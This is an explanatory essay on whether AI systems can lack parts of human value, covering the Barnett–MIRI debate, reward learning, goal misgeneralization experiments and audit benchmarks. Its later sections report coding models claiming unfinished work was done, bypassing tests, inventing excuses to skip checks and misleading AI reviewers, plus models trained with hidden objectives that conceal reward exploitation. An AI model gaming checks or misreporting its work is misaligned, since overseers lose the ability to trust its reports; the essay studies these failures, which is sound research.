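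A small target is also not always hard to hit. Forethought notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for designs that fly. MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future would be less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to 5–10% after considering how people might converge on good values or compromise.

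### Ruinous, costly or minor

Omitting a component of human value is ruinous if the other components are worth little without it, the AI is powerful enough to remove it almost everywhere, and other people can't restore it. Consciousness best meets these conditions. Omitting concern for suffering is also ruinous, but because it could make the future worse than an empty one.

Omitting a component loses only part of the total value if that component mostly adds its own share, or if the AI controls only part of the world. If ten components contribute equally and an AI eliminates one, people lose at most a tenth of the value, and less if the AI uses the freed resources to increase the other nine. If an AI ignored consciousness but controlled only 30% of resources, it could destroy all the value in its own share while other agents protected the rest. Omitting variety could destroy nearly all the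 value or only part of it, depending on how much a repeated pleasure is worth.

Many omissions would be minor. People might easily supply the missing thing themselves, as they could with handwritten letters, or the AI might leave it alone because it doesn't use resources the AI wants. The AI might also provide it because people want it, if the AI cares about what they want and doesn't change their wishes to suit itself. A gap that would be ruinous in a very powerful AI can be harmless in a weak one.

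## Do language models trained on human writing still lack anything?

Most of the imaginary machines described so far had only the information their designers gave them. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people praise, blame, apologise and argue about what matters. It will answer no when asked whether a household robot should cook the cat, although nobody gave it a rule about the sentimental value of pets.

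In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that people should be more optimistic because GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He recalled an older essay by Yudkowsky in which you want a genie to save your mother from a building and wish for her to be further from its centre. The genie throws her out, since the wish didn't mention her health, which you also cared about. In a 2017 talk, Soares made a similar point with Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its objective includes filling the cauldron but nothing else Mickey cares about.

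Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But they also described a separate problem of obtaining an explicit function that scores outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Understanding human values would not be enough to provide this function, because an AI might still lie or say nothing. GPT-4 answered openly when people asked whether an outcome was good or bad, so Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers as the function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

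If he is right, nobody needs to complete Frankena's list. Designers could describe an outcome to a language model and ask what is wrong with it, and the answer might include something they had forgotten. On this view, the complexity of human values is a problem only for designers who try to write an objective by hand.

This method still depends on the description. A model told that a factory will produce "millions of smiling, contented figures" might not realise that the figures are dolls. Ordinary human judgement may also not be enough for a strong optimiser, which searches for outcomes unlike any that ordinary people have judged. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgement, and says that MIRI's early essays didn't demand it. That is a fair answer about the essays, but it doesn't establish how accurate the function has to be.

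### Knowing and caring

MIRI's reply predates language models and was summed up in 2013 by Rob Bensinger, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, in the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Programmers have to give an AI its first objective before it is clever enough to understand what they meant. Once it does understand, it judges everything by that objective, including any proposal to replace it with a better one. As Barnett points out, Bensinger's genie is not disobedient, since it cares a great deal about the objective its programmers gave it, but that objective doesn't include what they really intended.

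Language models weaken the timing part of this argument. Developers first train the models to predict text, which gives them a good grasp of human values, and shape their behaviour afterwards. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceding that neither Yudkowsky nor the colleague had expected AI to become so good at language so early.

Barnett did not persuade Yudkowsky, who replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because getting any preference into an AI is difficult and unreliable, and a preference with many parts is harder to get in correctly than a simple one.

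Barnett's supporters replied that if a language model can already say what is good, developers don't have to put all the detail into the AI's preferences, only a short instruction to ask the model. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a language model built into the AI would be a much better adviser than a stranger on the telephone, who is slower than the AI and lacks the context, because the model could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened. But the AI would still have to want the advice, and not reword its questions to get the answer it preferred.

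Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences rather than having them. If a model reliably follows its guidelines after training, it might be acting on those preferences, and an outside observer couldn't tell. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but he doubted whether powerful AIs would care robustly. They would have to care about nothing that conflicted with those preferences, apply them correctly in new situations, and keep to them under much greater optimisation pressure.

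### What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Both sides of the disagreement expect a model to do well on an ethics exam, so a good score can't settle it. Cases in which the model would gain by acting against its own judgement are more useful. For example, researchers could give a coding model a task that it can appear to finish by disabling a test, then describe the same shortcut to a fresh copy and ask whether it is acceptable. If the copy answers that it is, the model lacks the knowledge. If the copy answers that it isn't, but the original takes the shortcut anyway, the model has the knowledge but didn't act on it.

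One such case would prove little. People who care about their health still eat cake, and a model may fail to apply what it has learned when the task draws its attention elsewhere. A pattern across many cases would be more informative. If the gap between judgement and conduct shrank as models improved, including on work that nobody was likely to check, that would support Barnett's optimism. If the gap persisted wherever training had rewarded something other than what the model judged to be right, that would support MIRI's view.

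Kovarik said he would change his mind if there were a language model that nobody could "jailbreak", meaning trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. This is a sensible test because a value that disappears when someone rephrases a request is not very robust. Such a model would not fully answer Yudkowsky, because his prediction is about systems far more powerful than any that researchers can test today. Good behaviour in current models therefore counts in favour of Barnett's view but does not refute Yudkowsky's.

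### From text to a written specification

Modern training usually combines prediction of human text, a written specification of good behaviour, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks that a computer can check. Any of these can remove a value that the model learned from another, so a model may not act on a value it once learned.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, teaches it about many values without selecting among them. Because the model learns to continue any document, it can write the lines of an honest referee or a crooked one. It also learns less about things people rarely write down, such as the dinner host's objection to secret recording, although novels and complaints cover a surprising number of these.

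Some values that people might want in a powerful AI are not ordinary human values. One reply to Barnett gave the examples of corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) and having a low impact on the world. Few people live by either. As someone answered, people discuss both ideas, so the training text must include them. But reading a definition of corrigibility is different from reading thousands of examples of someone practising it, which is how a model learns about kindness from the text.

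Developers use a specification to say which of these values the model should follow. The *Model Spec*, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, contains a few hard rules, a larger set of defaults that users can change, and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI does not claim to have written down everything that matters. It compares the document to a national constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it. OpenAI also expects that, as systems act more independently, people will have to rely more on general dispositions that can't always be turned into rules, such as expressing uncertainty well and avoiding bad surprises.

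One of the omissions is deliberate. OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, but the company does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If they decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what was good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody. That worry is reasonable, but the omission means that the specification must protect third parties in some other way when an instruction would harm them and no specific rule forbids it.

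The *Model Spec* protects things that nobody has named partly through its guidance on side effects, under which a model should keep its actions in proportion to the task, prefer reversible ones and avoid unpleasant surprises. Russell's assistant would have broken this guidance, since delaying a plane is a disproportionate way to save a dinner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of holding unmentioned attributes fixed works similarly. Anthropic's constitution also has passages on severity, reversibility and consent that could apply to harms its writers never imagined. A model following such guidance must still recognise a harm before it can weigh it.

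Both the model and the document can lag behind. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified what kinds of relationship a model may have with teenagers, explained how to handle false premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first version had come out in 2024. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully match even the current text:

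- Training may not have caught up with the latest changes.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that the specification forbids.
- No training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.
- A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many statements in the *Model Spec* as possible. These can show where a model departs from the document, but because they are drawn from it, they are unlikely to reveal a value that it leaves out.

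### What preference labels leave undecided

Developers often turn general guidance into behaviour by collecting pairs of answers to the same request and having a person or another AI choose the better one. They then use the choices to train a reward model that scores new answers. The reward model can fail to capture a value even if everybody who made the choices cared about it.

Reward models usually give answers A and B scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and predict that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Suppose the score is *aH* + *bC*, where *H* is how helpful an answer is, *C* is how well it respects other people's consent, and *a* and *b* are weights learned in training. If both answers respect consent equally, *C* cancels out and the difference in scores is *a* times the difference in helpfulness. With *a* = 2 and a difference in helpfulness of 1, the model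 predicts that people will prefer the more helpful answer 88% of the time, whether *b* is 0 or 100. Pairs like this therefore can't be used to estimate the weight people give to consent, however many are collected.

Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, however, so it should contain everything that model knows, as one of Barnett's readers pointed out. It may connect consent with good answers before it is trained on any comparison pairs. If that connection is too weak, only pairs that differ in how they treat consent can correct it.

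In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) examined which values appeared in three public datasets that developers have used to train language models. They built a classification of human values from articles in nine philosophy and social science journals. Five annotators then used it to label 6,501 texts from a dataset published by Anthropic, and agreed closely when they all labelled the same 200 texts.

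| Group of values | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information for practical use | 2,403 | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.1% |
| Wellbeing and peace | 386 | 5.9% |
| Justice, human rights and animal rights | 203 | 3.1% |

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. Justice and rights were again the rarest group, at 1.76% of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM and 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons. The last figure is about 8 texts out of 19,578, and it is very rough because the classifier was wrong in about one in six of the cases that people checked.

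The audit's percentages are weaker evidence of what the models learned than they appear. In Anthropic's data, justice and rights made up 1.76% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, and the shares of the most common groups were also nearly the same in both. The labels seem mostly to reflect a conversation's topic. A question about the fastest way to lose ten pounds counted as wellbeing, and one about which branch of the military is largest counted as wisdom. But a reward model learns from the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one, which these totals don't capture. For WebGPT, the researchers classified only one of the two answers to each question, so they couldn't compare them.

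People can hold a value strongly even if they rarely mention it. Decent people oppose slavery, for example, but most of their conversations never touch on it. About 3,000 preferred answers in Anthropic's data concerned justice or rights, which might be enough if they were varied and well chosen. Obi and colleagues are more pessimistic, because they think variety and quality matter as well as number, and that so few examples make it virtually impossible to capture the full range of people's preferences about justice and rights. Some of the preferred answers were also plainly bad. When a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, the preferred answer suggested changing the definition of "woman", which teaches a reward model to favour the kind of answer it should penalise.

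These datasets are several years old, so the audit is a better guide to past training than to current training. It still shows how far examples can differ from stated principles. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission, yet rights were among the rarest subjects in public data of the kind developers use to teach models what people prefer.

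### Work that looks finished

Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Suppose a coding model skips part of a job and the remaining code passes every test. If the tests alone decide the reward, a report that admits the omission gets the same reward as one that conceals it, so training gives the model no reason to be honest. If the reward instead comes from a person or an AI who reads the report and is more impressed when the job looks finished, concealing the omission gets a higher reward, and training discourages honesty.

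Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes behaviour that fits this account. Its author, who works on AI safety, mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came before Opus 5. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems. One model ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that the setup had failed, and reported that the job was done. Another, asked to change how a program ran its tasks, wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new code.

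Simple countermeasures helped only partly. When the models had to complete a checklist before stopping, they invented time limits as an excuse for skipping items. When they also had to state that the work was complete before they could exit, they sometimes did so falsely. Other AIs reviewing the work caught many problems, but persuasive write-ups misled them too, occasionally even when they were looking for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

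This bears on the dispute between Barnett and MIRI. When the author asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The model could identify the failure but hadn't mentioned it before being asked, which looks like the genie that knows and doesn't care. Yet a model with no concern for honesty would presumably have lied when asked. Honesty seems to be present, but either too weak to make the model volunteer bad news or active only when a question brings it up.

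Redwood Research attributes the behaviour mainly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The author describes a collection of habits that made work look successful, and doesn't think the models are pursuing a hidden plan. Some cases may be incompetence, as when a model reports success by mistake because it failed to detect that its new code is never used. The author says it is often unclear which explanation applies.

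The evidence also comes largely from one person's experience with unusually difficult tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. Some other users told the author that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, oversells its work less. AI companies view their own models more favourably. Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on nearly every dimension it could measure, and OpenAI reports that its newer models comply with the *Model Spec* better than older ones did. The author replies that such misbehaviour appears mostly near the limit of what a model can do. That limit moves as models improve, so results on a fixed set of tests can improve while people who give the new model harder work see similar problems.

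The post includes forecasts that could help settle this. It gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as demanding for future models as the author's tasks were for these models, and about a 45% chance that it will virtually disappear. But it forecasts that something similar is very likely to persist on questions where experts disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Commercial pressure would do less to fix those cases, because customers complain far more readily about software that doesn't run than about a weak argument that reads well.

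## Why do good behaviour and passed tests not rule out a gap?

An AI that lacks a value can behave exactly like one that has it until it meets a situation where the value makes a difference. Developers mostly judge a model's values by watching what it does. If it refunds customers who deserve a refund and admits when its code is unfinished, they conclude that it cares about fairness and honesty, or at least acts as if it does. That conclusion is reasonable for situations like the ones they watched, but the model may behave differently in others.

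*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights for a user called Alice. Her score for a flight is −1 for each unit of price, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant doesn't know these weights, so it looks for weights that explain two choices she has made. One set that works is +1, −5 and +2, which would mean that Alice likes paying more and flying at night. Suppose the airline then offers two non-stop flights.

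| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: Alice takes | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: Alice takes | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New offer | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New offer | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

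Alice hates stops so much that she twice took the only non-stop flight, and both sets of weights predict those choices. The assistant had explained all her earlier choices, but it had never seen her choose between two non-stop flights. Now that it has to choose between two for her, it books the expensive night flight, which she likes much less than the other.

### When people make mistakes

The assistant assumed that Alice always books the flight she likes best. People often choose badly, and allowing for this makes their values much harder to infer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which records what they want, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, so if a man keeps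 losing at chess, the observer cannot tell from his losses whether he wants to win and plays badly, wants to lose and plays well, or does not care about the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching a person in more environments therefore need not help an AI work out what they want. If the AI acts on its best guess, it can't rule out a loss of value at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

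Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation, and simplicity can be measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One very short explanation of any behaviour is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and another is that they want nothing and just act that way. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases is much longer. Adding two minus signs to the realistic account produces an opposite account of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans to get as little of it as possible. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. These arguments assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely, so Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal.

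People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about one another that observation alone can't supply. Those assumptions may not hold for an AI, so it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a coding model that oversells its work is dishonest or incompetent. Developers can look for evidence beyond its behaviour, since they know how they trained the model and can examine its internal workings.

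### What unlimited data leave open

Suppose instead that people's choices follow a known pattern and developers can collect as many as they like. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts all possible reward functions into groups whose members would produce identical data. A learning system can find the right group, but it can't determine from the data which reward function in that group is correct.

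This is harmless if every member of the group recommends the same actions. For most kinds of data, they do as long as the AI stays in the environment where it learned. One exception is perfectly accurate comparisons, which show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. An AI needs to know how much better when it has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against a certainty of something good. Comparisons with mistakes can be more informative. If people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, their error rate shows how close the options are.

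The problem is worse if the environment changes. For example, a button might lead to result A or result B with equal probability. One reward function gives A 10 and B 0, another gives both 5, and a third gives A 0 and B 10. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average under all three, so the best behaviour is the same. If somebody rewires the button so that it always leads to A, pressing it is worth 10, 5 or 0, depending on the reward function.

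Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For many kinds of data, including demonstrations by an expert, the learned reward function could assign any value to an action whose consequences have changed. The result holds when the reward depends on the state an action leads to, as it does for the button. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour narrow the possibilities more, but they provide no information about events that are impossible in the training environment. If nobody could build a convincing doll during training, the data would not show how much the AI valued dolls.

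### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a trained system in an early experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple computer game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, and it learned to do so reliably.

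The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin had always coincided with reaching the end, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but the intended goal doesn't.

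Even "reach the end" did not quite describe the agent's goal. The part of the agent that estimated how good each situation was gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the part that chose actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall and beyond it, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved right, at varying angles, got the coin in 55.50% of levels just by running into it, so the agent's score is little evidence of even a partial interest in coins. The researchers thought the trained agent might have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and other hazards. Their paper promotes a proprietary remedy from Armstrong's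 company, but this comparison doesn't depend on it. In their own replication, Shah and colleagues found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

The fault was easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, which greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. In a similar maze game, however, an agent meant to find cheese kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. In each case, the researchers also had to know which two things to separate.

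Training can produce the wrong goal even when it contains the necessary information. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. It had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields had worked well enough in training. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

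These experiments show that an agent can be trained on a correct reward, achieve excellent results in training, and still behave in a way that gives no weight to what the reward was for. The agents are tiny by current standards, so the experiments do not show how often a modern language model would make such mistakes.

### Rare situations

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small number of unusual training levels can matter. Training usually gets close to the best possible behaviour but rarely reaches it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training gets within 0.001 of the best possible average. An otherwise optimal agent that fails completely in one situation in 10,000 falls at most 0.0001 short of that average, well within the margin. Training could therefore end with such an agent, though their theorem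 doesn't establish how likely this is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest repeatedly searching for situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved, and training it on those. In their simulated mazes, existing methods of this kind reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The approach assumes developers can train the agent in situations where the proxy and the true goal differ, and can score its behaviour there correctly.

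Tests can also miss a gap because the situations that reveal it are rare, even if testers would recognise the failure immediately. If a value matters in 1 of 10,000 situations, and the AI goes wrong whenever it matters, the probability that 10,000 independent tests all miss the gap is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Reducing this to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. If the AI goes wrong only half the time when the value matters, 10,000 tests miss the gap about 61% of the time. If a system handled ten million situations a day, then at the same rate, the value would matter in about 1,000 of them.

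The tests also have to be independent. If a company writes 100 scenarios and rewords each 100 times, it has 10,000 tests but may have covered little more than 100 situations. A hundred independent tests would miss the gap 99% of the time.

Good testers look for difficult cases, as the CoinRun researchers did when they moved the coin. One well-chosen test can reveal more than thousands of random ones, but to choose it, testers need some idea of what might be missing.

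### Values the testers have not thought of

More tests don't help if the testers wouldn't recognise a failure. Suppose a value matters in a fraction *p* of situations, the AI always violates it there, and testers recognise the violation with probability *r*. The chance that *n* independent tests reveal the gap is 1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. If *r* is zero, this chance is zero for any *n*. A Roman slave owner would have found nothing wrong with an AI that bought and sold slaves as he did, however long he tested it.

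Testers can also know exactly what they want without anticipating how a system might fail to provide it. Shah and colleagues describe a program for diagnosing skin cancer that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. If rulers usually appeared next to malignant lesions in the test photographs, the program could have scored well. Somebody had to suspect the rulers before they could design a test to expose the problem.

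People may be better testers than their lists of values suggest because, like the dinner host, they can object to violations of values they have never listed. But they have to notice the violation, and someone looking at a lifelike doll that seems cheerful might not realise that it feels nothing. AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but reviewers with the same specification and similar training data may overlook the same things.

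### Objectives that pass and still end badly

Cross and colleagues show that an AI can still cause a disaster even if its objective is guaranteed to agree with human values about nearly every possible state of the world. Such a guarantee would be much stronger than passing a set of tests.

In the model, people score states with a function *f* and the AI scores them with *g*. Training guarantees only that *g* is close to *f* in some specified way. The AI then optimises *g*. At first, every state has some chance of occurring. As optimisation pressure increases, the average value of *g* rises, and in the limit almost all the probability falls on states where *g* is near its maximum.

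An objective *g* is *catastrophic* if this process drives the average value of *f* down to the worst level that any state has. It is *η-catastrophic* if the average ends no higher than some level η, where η is below the best that people could achieve. Under both definitions, this must happen from every starting point and for every method of optimisation that fits the description, so an objective that leads to disaster under only some methods doesn't count.

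#### One wrong state in four

The simplest version of the model has a finite number of states. People and the AI each score every state from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the two scores differ for at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Switch settings | Human score | AI's score |
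|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, but it now ranks the crash highest. Suppose all four states start out equally likely, and the optimiser multiplies each state's probability by e^(*kg*), where *k* measures optimisation pressure, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 31% when *k* is 1, 70% when *k* is 10 and over 99% when *k* is 50. Over the same range, the average human score falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01.

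If no state gets a perfect human score, a catastrophic objective can pass whenever β is large enough to allow one wrong state. Twenty two-way switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so an error rate of less than one in a million could be enough. Ten thousand random tests would have only about a 1% chance of finding the wrong setting. An engineer could do much better by first testing the settings that might cause a crash, if she could recognise them.

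People are safer if they consider some states perfect. If they gave a score of 1 to both trains going straight, that state would tie with the crash for the AI's highest score, and an optimiser might choose either. To make disaster certain, the AI's objective would also have to score the perfect state below 1, so it would have to be wrong about two states instead of one. In general, provided people use at least three different scores, a catastrophic objective must be wrong about every perfect state and one other state.

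#### A thin spike

In the continuous version, a state is a point with one or more coordinates, which could represent the positions of all the atoms in a limited space. Scores change smoothly from one state to the next, and both *f* and *g* must equal 0 at some state and 1 at another. Training guarantees that the probability of the two scores differing by more than α on a sampled state is less than β.

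Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic objective can always meet this condition, however small α and β are. Suppose the world has one coordinate between 0 and 1, testers sample it evenly, α is 0.1 and β is 0.001. A catastrophic objective can be built like this:

1. Find a state that people give a score of 0.
2. Copy *f*, but raise every score below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every score above 0.95 to 0.95. No score changes by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance.
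3. Add a spike at the worst state that rises to 1 and is 0.0004 wide.
4. Add a spike of the same width somewhere else that goes down to 0, since the model requires every objective to reach 0.

The spikes cover at most 0.0008 of the world, so the objective passes. But the only state it scores at 1 is the worst state by human standards, and a strong enough optimiser will reach it. If developers reduced β to one in a billion, an objective with a narrower spike would still pass.

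Strong optimisation can do only limited damage if an objective is nearly right about *every* outcome. The guarantee here covers only almost every outcome, so the objective could still be badly wrong about a tiny fraction of them, and the optimiser searches those too for the highest score. Testing the worst state directly would rule out a falsely high score for that state, but a state almost as bad could still have one.

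#### Caring about everything at the wrong rates

In the third version, people care about several attributes, and training guarantees that the AI cares about all of them. Increasing one attribute while the others stay the same raises both the human score and the AI's. But the AI may trade attributes against each other at different rates than people would, so its objective is a tradeoff proxy.

Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. Suppose the owner's score is meals plus 10 times satisfaction, while the AI's is meals plus 2 times satisfaction.

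| Ingredients | Meals | Satisfaction out of 10 | Owner's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 40 | 9 | 130 | 58 |
| Moderate | 70 | 7 | 140 | 84 |
| Cheapest | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If a tester asked the AI to choose between two plans with the same number of meals, it would always pick the one that customers preferred. It would therefore pass any test of whether it values satisfaction at all. Yet it buys the cheapest ingredients and serves 100 meals that nobody enjoys, which is the plan the owner likes least of the three.

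An AI of this kind ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. It would never choose an outcome with no meals served and dissatisfied customers, because it could improve both. But when there are limits to how far the attributes can vary, every point on the frontier maximises some tradeoff proxy. An η-catastrophic proxy therefore exists exactly when people score some point on the frontier at η or lower. If they would be happy with every point, no tradeoff proxy can do much harm. A fully catastrophic proxy is possible only if the worst outcome is also on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider unnatural.

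#### How likely are such objectives?

Cross and colleagues prove that these objectives exist, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce them. They admit that the objective with spikes is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict condition to agree well with human values. To estimate the risk, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible objective. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on how one describes it. This preference alone therefore doesn't determine how likely each objective is.

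A preference for simplicity probably makes an isolated spike at the worst possible state unlikely, because the AI would have to learn an elaborate exception that nothing in training rewarded. It gives less protection against a missing component, since leaving something out can make an objective simpler. The CoinRun agent made this kind of error. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, and moving right appeared easier to learn than finding a coin.

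## Which methods look for a missing value, and what have they found?

A hidden goal produces a pattern that investigators can look for. If a travel assistant secretly favours one hotel chain, it will recommend that chain too often, and investigators can count the recommendations. An assistant that gives no weight to neighbours' sleep has no such bias. It books a flat for a quiet family just as a considerate assistant would, and the gap shows only when it books the same flat for an all-night party.

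Someone can notice the gap only by comparing the booking with what a considerate assistant would have done. The standard might be a list of values, another AI or a person's objection. Any of these can be incomplete too, so it matters whether a method can reveal a gap that its users didn't already suspect.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide that it did so. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

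AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced four versions per behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

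It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied scraps of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been penalised for confessing. For these models, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

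Sheshadri and colleagues found it easy to check a hypothesis but hard to think of the right one. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that examined the model's internal workings picked up signs of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

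These audits test whether an investigator can find a value that a model has, not whether they can notice one that is missing. One of the models gives animals so much weight that it withholds information from users who might harm them, and the investigator, using only conversation, found this in 60 of 64 runs. The benchmark doesn't include a model that gives animals no weight. Such a model would explain clearly and politely how to clear mice from a barn, and an investigator might see only a helpful answer.

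Some of the planted behaviours could be described as absences. One model gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, so it lacks candour towards them. The investigator rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. But that clue came from the training that had planted the behaviour. If a value is missing because nobody thought to include it, there may be no such training to leave a clue.

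A direct test would remove one concern from a model's training and see whether investigators could name it. They would have as many hypotheses to consider and probably fewer clues. Models also sometimes recognise a test and act differently in it, which weakens any evidence from their behaviour.

### Listing the values a model expresses

Investigators could avoid some guesswork by listing every value a model expresses and looking for what is missing. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) compiled such a list from 700,000 of people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude models over eight days in February 2025. They excluded mainly factual conversations, leaving 308,210, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values each answer expressed. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal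 agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and found the labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

The result was a list of 3,307 values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Three-quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. A few rare values were unwelcome, such as "dominance" and "amorality", and these led the researchers to possible cases of users bypassing Claude's safeguards.

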